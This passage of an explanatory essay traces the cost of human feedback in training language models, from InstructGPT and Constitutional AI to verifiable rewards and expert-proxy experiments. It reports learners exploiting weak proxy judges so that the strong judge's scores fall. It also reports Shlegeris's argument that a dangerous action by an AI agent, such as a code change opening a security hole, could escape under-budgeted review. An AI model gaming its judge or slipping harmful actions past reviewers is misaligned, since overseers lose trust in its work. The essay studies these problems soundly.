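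The researchers hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. The acknowledgements name 36 contractors, but the paper gives neither the total number nor the wage. New labellers did paid practice on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that reading the post first would have hidden. The labellers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

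The training set took thousands of hours of labelling. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor working for 320 days) and covered a million episodes of one summary each. The 2017 footnote priced people at $7.25 an hour and a processor at $25 a day. If the labelling took 3,000 hours, then at those prices the labels would have cost roughly $21,750, or 34 cents each, and the computing $8,000, or 0.8 cents an episode. One label would have cost as much as about 42 episodes, so Christiano's 2016 guess of a thousand again looks too high.

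Labels were still expensive enough to ration. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. But they collected only one label for most comparisons, because the time needed for two extra labels could go to two new comparisons. Discarding labels from labellers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

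### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, often failed to do what people asked. Given a request for a story, it might continue with more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human labels to turn it into InstructGPT, a model trained to carry out requests, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

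About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, did most of the labelling. They wrote the answers for a training set of 12,725 examples. They also ranked the model's own answers to 33,207 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. A ranking of nine gives less information than 36 separate judgements, because its pairs overlap, but the contractor has to read the prompt only once. Finally, the researchers trained the model on 31,144 unlabelled customer prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

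If ranking the answers to one prompt took five minutes, the whole set took about 2,800 hours, or 70 hours for each contractor.

Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Turning it into InstructGPT took 4.9 more for learning from the written answers and 60 for reinforcement learning, together 1.8% of the original training. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

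In 2017, when the agent learned a game from scratch in a day, labels cost more than the computing. By 2022 the total cost included training GPT-3, and labels were a small part of it. This is close to what Christiano had hoped for in *AI control on the cheap*, where he thought society could cope with aligned systems that cost 10% more.

Training on feedback also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drawback that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. Like Christiano, they were concerned that developers might not adopt a safer method if it made their product worse.

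Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-3 on existing labels, each with about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Christiano had predicted in *Efficient feedback* that developers might have plenty of ordinary labelled data but few judgements of what the current system does. Here, a small number of such judgements improved the model more than a million ordinary examples did.

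Ouyang and colleagues still had only one contractor judge most comparisons, "for cost reasons", and wrote that it would be "prohibitively expensive" for people to supervise a model on every task it performs.

### What a pretrained model already knows

The network trained to play Atari games in 2017 had to learn from experience and human comparisons what an enemy ship looked like. GPT-3 could already write a letter, translate a sentence or shorten an article if the user worded the prompt well. Human labels were needed to train it to produce the kind of text people wanted, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it to write.

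The difference is clearest on tasks where InstructGPT had almost no labels. More than 96% of its training data was in English, and contractors had instructions to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with ideas for other stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT could also explain what a list does in a piece of code. Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked these examples and give no success rate, and they note that the model often answers in English when asked a question in another language.

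In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on Reddit posts and then used it on news articles. It predicted which news summary a labeller would prefer 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

They also measured how far a larger pretrained network can substitute for more human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8 points, roughly the gain expected from tripling the comparisons. This substitution has a limit, because the largest network trained on all the data was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

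More labels of the same kind would not have fixed some of InstructGPT's faults. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Few training prompts contained a false assumption, so the model was rarely trained to reject one. A small number of labels on questions with false assumptions would have helped more with this fault than another 30,000 on ordinary questions.

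### Written principles in place of labels

A model that can read instructions can also be asked to judge answers by written criteria. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers "without any human feedback labels for harms". People wrote a short list of principles, which the paper calls a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a request that might lead to a harmful answer, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and writes a better one. Developers then train it on the improved answers. In the second, a model reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices instead of human comparisons to train a reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, so the method replaced only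 part of the human labelling.

One aim was to save time when the developers changed their minds about how the assistant should behave. If they decided that it should explain its objection when it refuses a request, a model judge would let them edit a sentence and run the judging again, instead of writing new instructions, retraining human labellers and collecting thousands of new comparisons.

*Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) gives an early measure of how much less GPT-3 labels cost than human ones. Its experiments trained smaller models on text labelled by GPT-3 and compared the cost with that of the human labels needed for the same performance. GPT-3 saved 96% on classifying sentences as positive or negative, 93.8% on a summarisation task, and between 50% and 75% on other tasks. These figures give only a rough idea of what model feedback saves, because the labels were for fixed examples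 and did not judge the behaviour of a system in training. The model and prices are also out of date.

Developers have since changed reinforcement learning from human feedback in several ways. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, still describe it as a standard method, but they also list newer ones, including training directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, using judges that reason in words before they score, and giving judges rubrics written by people or models.

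### How these judges differ from ALBA's

Constitutional AI divides the work in a similar way to ALBA, which proposed six years earlier that people should score only the weakest agent and models should score the rest. In Constitutional AI, people set the standard and a model applies it many thousands of times.

ALBA's judge, however, was much stronger than the agent it scored. It might consist of fifty copies working together for longer, so it could notice what a single agent would miss. In Constitutional AI, the judge is a single model reading two answers, and it isn't meant to be more capable than the model being trained.

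Under ALBA's limit on the compute used for judging, a judge made of fifty copies of a model could score only one episode in fifty. A single model could score every episode under the same limit, if judging an answer takes about as much compute as writing it. Christiano had to find a way for agents to learn from episodes that nobody scored, but developers who used a single model as the judge could avoid most of that problem.

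Saving human feedback this way can leave a judge that the learner outgrows or fools. Ye and Benton used small models both to do a task and to score it, with grading instructions they had written for a much stronger model. The stronger model's scores for the learner's work rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the small model's own scores kept rising. Even when training stopped at the best point, one small model gained only 8% of the improvement that direct scores from the stronger model could produce, and another gained 39%. Christiano's reason for making the judge stronger than the agent therefore still applies, at least to the two tasks in these experiments, story writing and research planning.

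In ALBA, every standard begins with a person's scores of the weakest agent's work, while a constitutional judge gets its standard from a written sentence. The judge can apply that sentence because it learned English, and a good deal about what people call harmful, from text that people wrote for other reasons. Christiano couldn't have built ALBA's bottom level that way in 2016.

### Rewards that a program can check

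From 2024 on, developers trained a new kind of language model, called a reasoning model, to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Much of this training uses *verifiable rewards*, which depend on whether the model's work passes a check by a program. The program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code the model wrote. Ye and Benton credit the method with large gains in mathematics, logic puzzles, formal proofs and programming, and cite DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one example.

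This kind of training needs no human judgements of the model's behaviour. People have to produce the problems and their answers or tests, just as someone had to find where the Atari console stored the score, but that work doesn't grow with the amount of training. If the model attempts each of 10,000 problems 200 times, the program scores two million episodes with the same 10,000 answers.

Unlike ratings of written answers, known answers also don't go out of date. The correct result of a sum can be used to check every attempt, including those by future models.

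The method works only where a program can check for success. Ye and Benton call the remaining tasks "fuzzy" and give alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. A reasoning model sold as an assistant also has to be polite and useful, which no program checks against a known answer.

### An hour of an expert's time

When ordinary people could judge all of a model's work, a developer who needed more labels could hire more people. For advanced work, the developer has to hire specialists, who take longer over each judgement. Ye and Benton describe cases where only a small group of people can judge well enough, and cases where judging a single output properly takes too much time. They expect expert supervision to become more expensive as models produce more complex work.

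In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that researchers were paying too much attention to tasks that no person can judge. He had worked on the 2018 amplification paper, which dealt with such tasks. He now thought the more central case was an AI system that takes many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time.

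Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on checking a million actions, or $10 for each. One of the actions is a change to a large program. To decide whether the change opens a security hole, a reviewer needs to understand that part of the program, what the change was supposed to do and the tests the agent added. This takes an expert two hours, which costs $200 at an assumed $100 an hour. The developer could easily afford to check this one action, but checking every action at that price would cost $200 million.

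The distinction disappears for the subtlest actions, because understanding one of them might cost more than the whole project. Shlegeris expected much of the danger to come earlier, from systems not much more intelligent than people. He found it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would stay hidden if the developer spent its whole budget investigating it. He thought it could easily go unnoticed with a realistic budget for each action.

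He distinguished two ways that even good checking can fall short. Its *throughput* may be too low, so the budget doesn't buy enough labels, or its *latency* may be too high, so the labels arrive too late. If people must approve risky actions in advance, agents have to wait. Training on the system's current behaviour also works less well when labels come late, because by then the behaviour has changed. A developer can raise throughput by hiring more reviewers, but that doesn't make each review faster.

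Shlegeris also thought that if larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train a powerful system might be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and spend much more on each. He asked for research on how this trade-off changes with model size. A reader replied with an experiment in which larger models trained by reinforcement learning needed fewer samples, though it involved several agents learning together.

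In this respect Shlegeris's argument returns to the scalable oversight problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the owner of an office could judge the cleaning correctly but not very often. Feedback was scarce in the 2016 paper because the learner needed a very large number of labels, whereas in Shlegeris's case it is scarce because each label takes a long time. Pretraining has greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but it doesn't shorten the time a person needs to understand a complicated piece of work.

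### Ten times fewer expert samples

Ye and Benton tested how much expert time a developer could save. To imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves, they trained language models and used much stronger ones in place of the human expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, which Claude Opus 4.1 judged. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged.

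Ye and Benton first let the expert score everything, which required on the order of 100,000 judgements. On the expert's 100-point scale, the stories improved by 39 points and the research plans by 18. These gains are the most that training could achieve in each setting, and the paper reports the other methods' gains as a share of them.

The methods that need less expert feedback train the learner against a proxy for the expert, which is a judge built from the same weak model as the learner. Ye and Benton collect the expert's written comments on a sample of the learner's work, use them to improve the proxy, and train the learner against it. When the learner's work has changed, they pause training, collect comments on the new work and improve the proxy again. This loop is much like the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, except that the feedback is a page of reasoning instead of a choice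 between two video clips.

| How the proxy learns | Setting | Expert judgements needed | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the expert's comments | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) | 10 times fewer | 100% |
| Further training on the expert's comments | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Further training on the expert's comments | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
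| A rubric or examples in its instructions | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) | 30 times fewer | up to 35% |
| A rubric or examples in its instructions | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |

The last two rows describe in-context methods, which change only the text given to the proxy before it judges, not its network. They use few expert judgements, mostly to check whether the learner has begun to exploit the proxy and to choose between versions of the instructions. For the research plans, they did no better than the proxy with its original instructions, which reached 39%.

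The form of the feedback mattered a lot. In the story setting, Ye and Benton trained one proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the schedule that required the most. The learner began to exploit this proxy within 200 steps of each update. A proxy trained on the expert's comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. These results support the 2019 suggestion by Ziegler and colleagues that people describe what is wrong with a summary, provided that an expert can write useful comments without taking much longer.

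Active learning, which here meant choosing which work to show the expert, didn't help Ye and Benton. They tried picking the pieces on which the proxy's scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method beat picking at random when they used the comments in the proxy's instructions. Christiano and colleagues got mixed results from active learning in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit in 2018. After nine years, active learning is still the least successful of the remedies Christiano listed in *Efficient feedback*.

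Suppose a human expert needed half an hour to read a research plan, write comments and score it, and cost $100 an hour. The full 100,000 judgements would take 50,000 hours and cost $5 million, and a tenth of them would cost $500,000. A large company could pay either amount, but a university group probably couldn't afford even the smaller one. Both would also have to wait for the judgements. The lighter of Ye and Benton's two schedules for research plans has the expert judge 1,500 new plans every 250 training steps. That is 750 hours of work, so ten experts working full time would need almost two weeks between stretches of training.

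A language model did all the judging in these experiments, which is their main weakness as evidence about human time. The model never tires, and it writes a detailed report every time it is asked. Real experts might write less, disagree with each other or have different tastes. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

### Robots, where a person has to stand by

Some robotics researchers still aim mainly to reduce the human time that training requires. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm by having a person watch it practise and take over the controls when it gets stuck. They tried five tasks, including inserting a memory module into a computer and folding a towel.

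A person controlled the robot arm for 34.3% of its steps during training with HiL-SERL, an established method, and for almost half when the arm was learning to fold a towel. Deng and colleagues added a model that estimates whether the arm is making progress. When progress stalls, the model looks up a similar failure in its memory, picks a good position that the arm reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards it. This cut the share of steps a person controlled to 14.6%, while the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

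Even the lower figure is about 27 times the 0.55% of play that people saw in a 2017 Atari run. It also understates the work, because it counts only the steps that the person controls and leaves out the time spent watching for moments when the model fails to recover. A simulated game can run at a hundred times its normal speed, but folding a real towel can't be sped up that way.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write that experiments with real people and robots are so slow and expensive that most researchers develop their methods with simulated people. They checked the simulations against 8 participants, who supervised a simulated robot through 24 training runs. In earlier simulations, the person steps in when the robot makes a bad move. The participants tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while, and their corrections were often poor. A method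 tuned on a simulated person may therefore do badly with a real one. The synthetic judge of 2017 posed a smaller risk of this kind, but Christiano and colleagues also ran every Atari game with human judges.

### A verdict on each assumption

| Assumption | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement costs far more than an agent's experience | Held for some tasks | One summary label cost perhaps 40 episodes. Robot practice takes as long as the supervision. |
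| A slow, reliable evaluation exists | Held for some tasks | Researchers who discussed a summary nearly always agreed. Harm was harder to judge. |
| Labels must concern what the system does now | Held for some tasks | Older labels were enough for mild training, but not for hard training against a proxy. |
| Research on learning from few labels will advance anyway | Held | Pretraining supplied most of the saving. |
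| Most useful tasks have no programmed reward | Held for some tasks | Mathematics and much programming now have one. |
| Labels rise in proportion to training | Failed | Verifiable rewards need no new labels as training continues. |
| Any adult can label | Held for some tasks | Contractors could rank everyday answers. Research plans need experts. |
| Developers' budgets are the size of a grant | Failed for companies | Ouyang and colleagues employed 40 contractors, though they still economised. |
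| A judge has to learn from labels on the task | Failed | *Constitutional AI* used written principles. Labels on the task still improve a judge. |

The early writers didn't assert the claim about proportion, so its failure doesn't count against them. Some of the other verdicts need more explanation.

Researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed 65% to 80% of the time when working separately, depending on how similar the summaries were, and about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. This is evidence that slow, thorough judgement can be reliable, as the early writers expected, although discussion may also lead people to share the same mistake. Harmfulness was harder to judge. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text.

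Developers could get modest improvements from older labels, but they needed new ones to optimize a model as far as possible. Only about 23% of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected included a summary from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues likewise took most of their comparisons from models they had trained on written examples alone. Both groups kept Ziegler and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the new text stayed similar to the text that people had judged. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, labellers at first liked the summaries better and then much less, until the reward model preferred the summaries that people disliked. In Ye and Benton's experiments, too, training against a fixed proxy eventually made the work worse.

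Ouyang and colleagues ran a small experiment with labellers who had not taken the screening test. These labellers agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Careful selection therefore made little difference for requests such as a children's story or a list of science-fiction books. The result is not evidence about proofs or security reviews, for which most of these labellers could not have given useful labels.

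The requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models give a rough count of how many useful tasks lack a programmed reward. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 18% were classification or questions with answers, which an automatic measure can score fairly well. The claim was right for that sample, but the sample predates reasoning models and the time when many people used language models to write whole programs. Customers who mainly want working code would give a different count.

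Others did advance learning from few labels, as hoped, but in a form that the 2016 proposals hardly mention. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent researchers seldom use the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", but that a reward model gives an agent the same benefit by letting it practise on unlabelled episodes. InstructGPT, for example, was trained this way on 31,144 unlabelled prompts. The largest saving in human feedback came from training GPT-3 on billions of words before anyone judged its answers, although its developers were trying to predict text and did not have that saving in mind.
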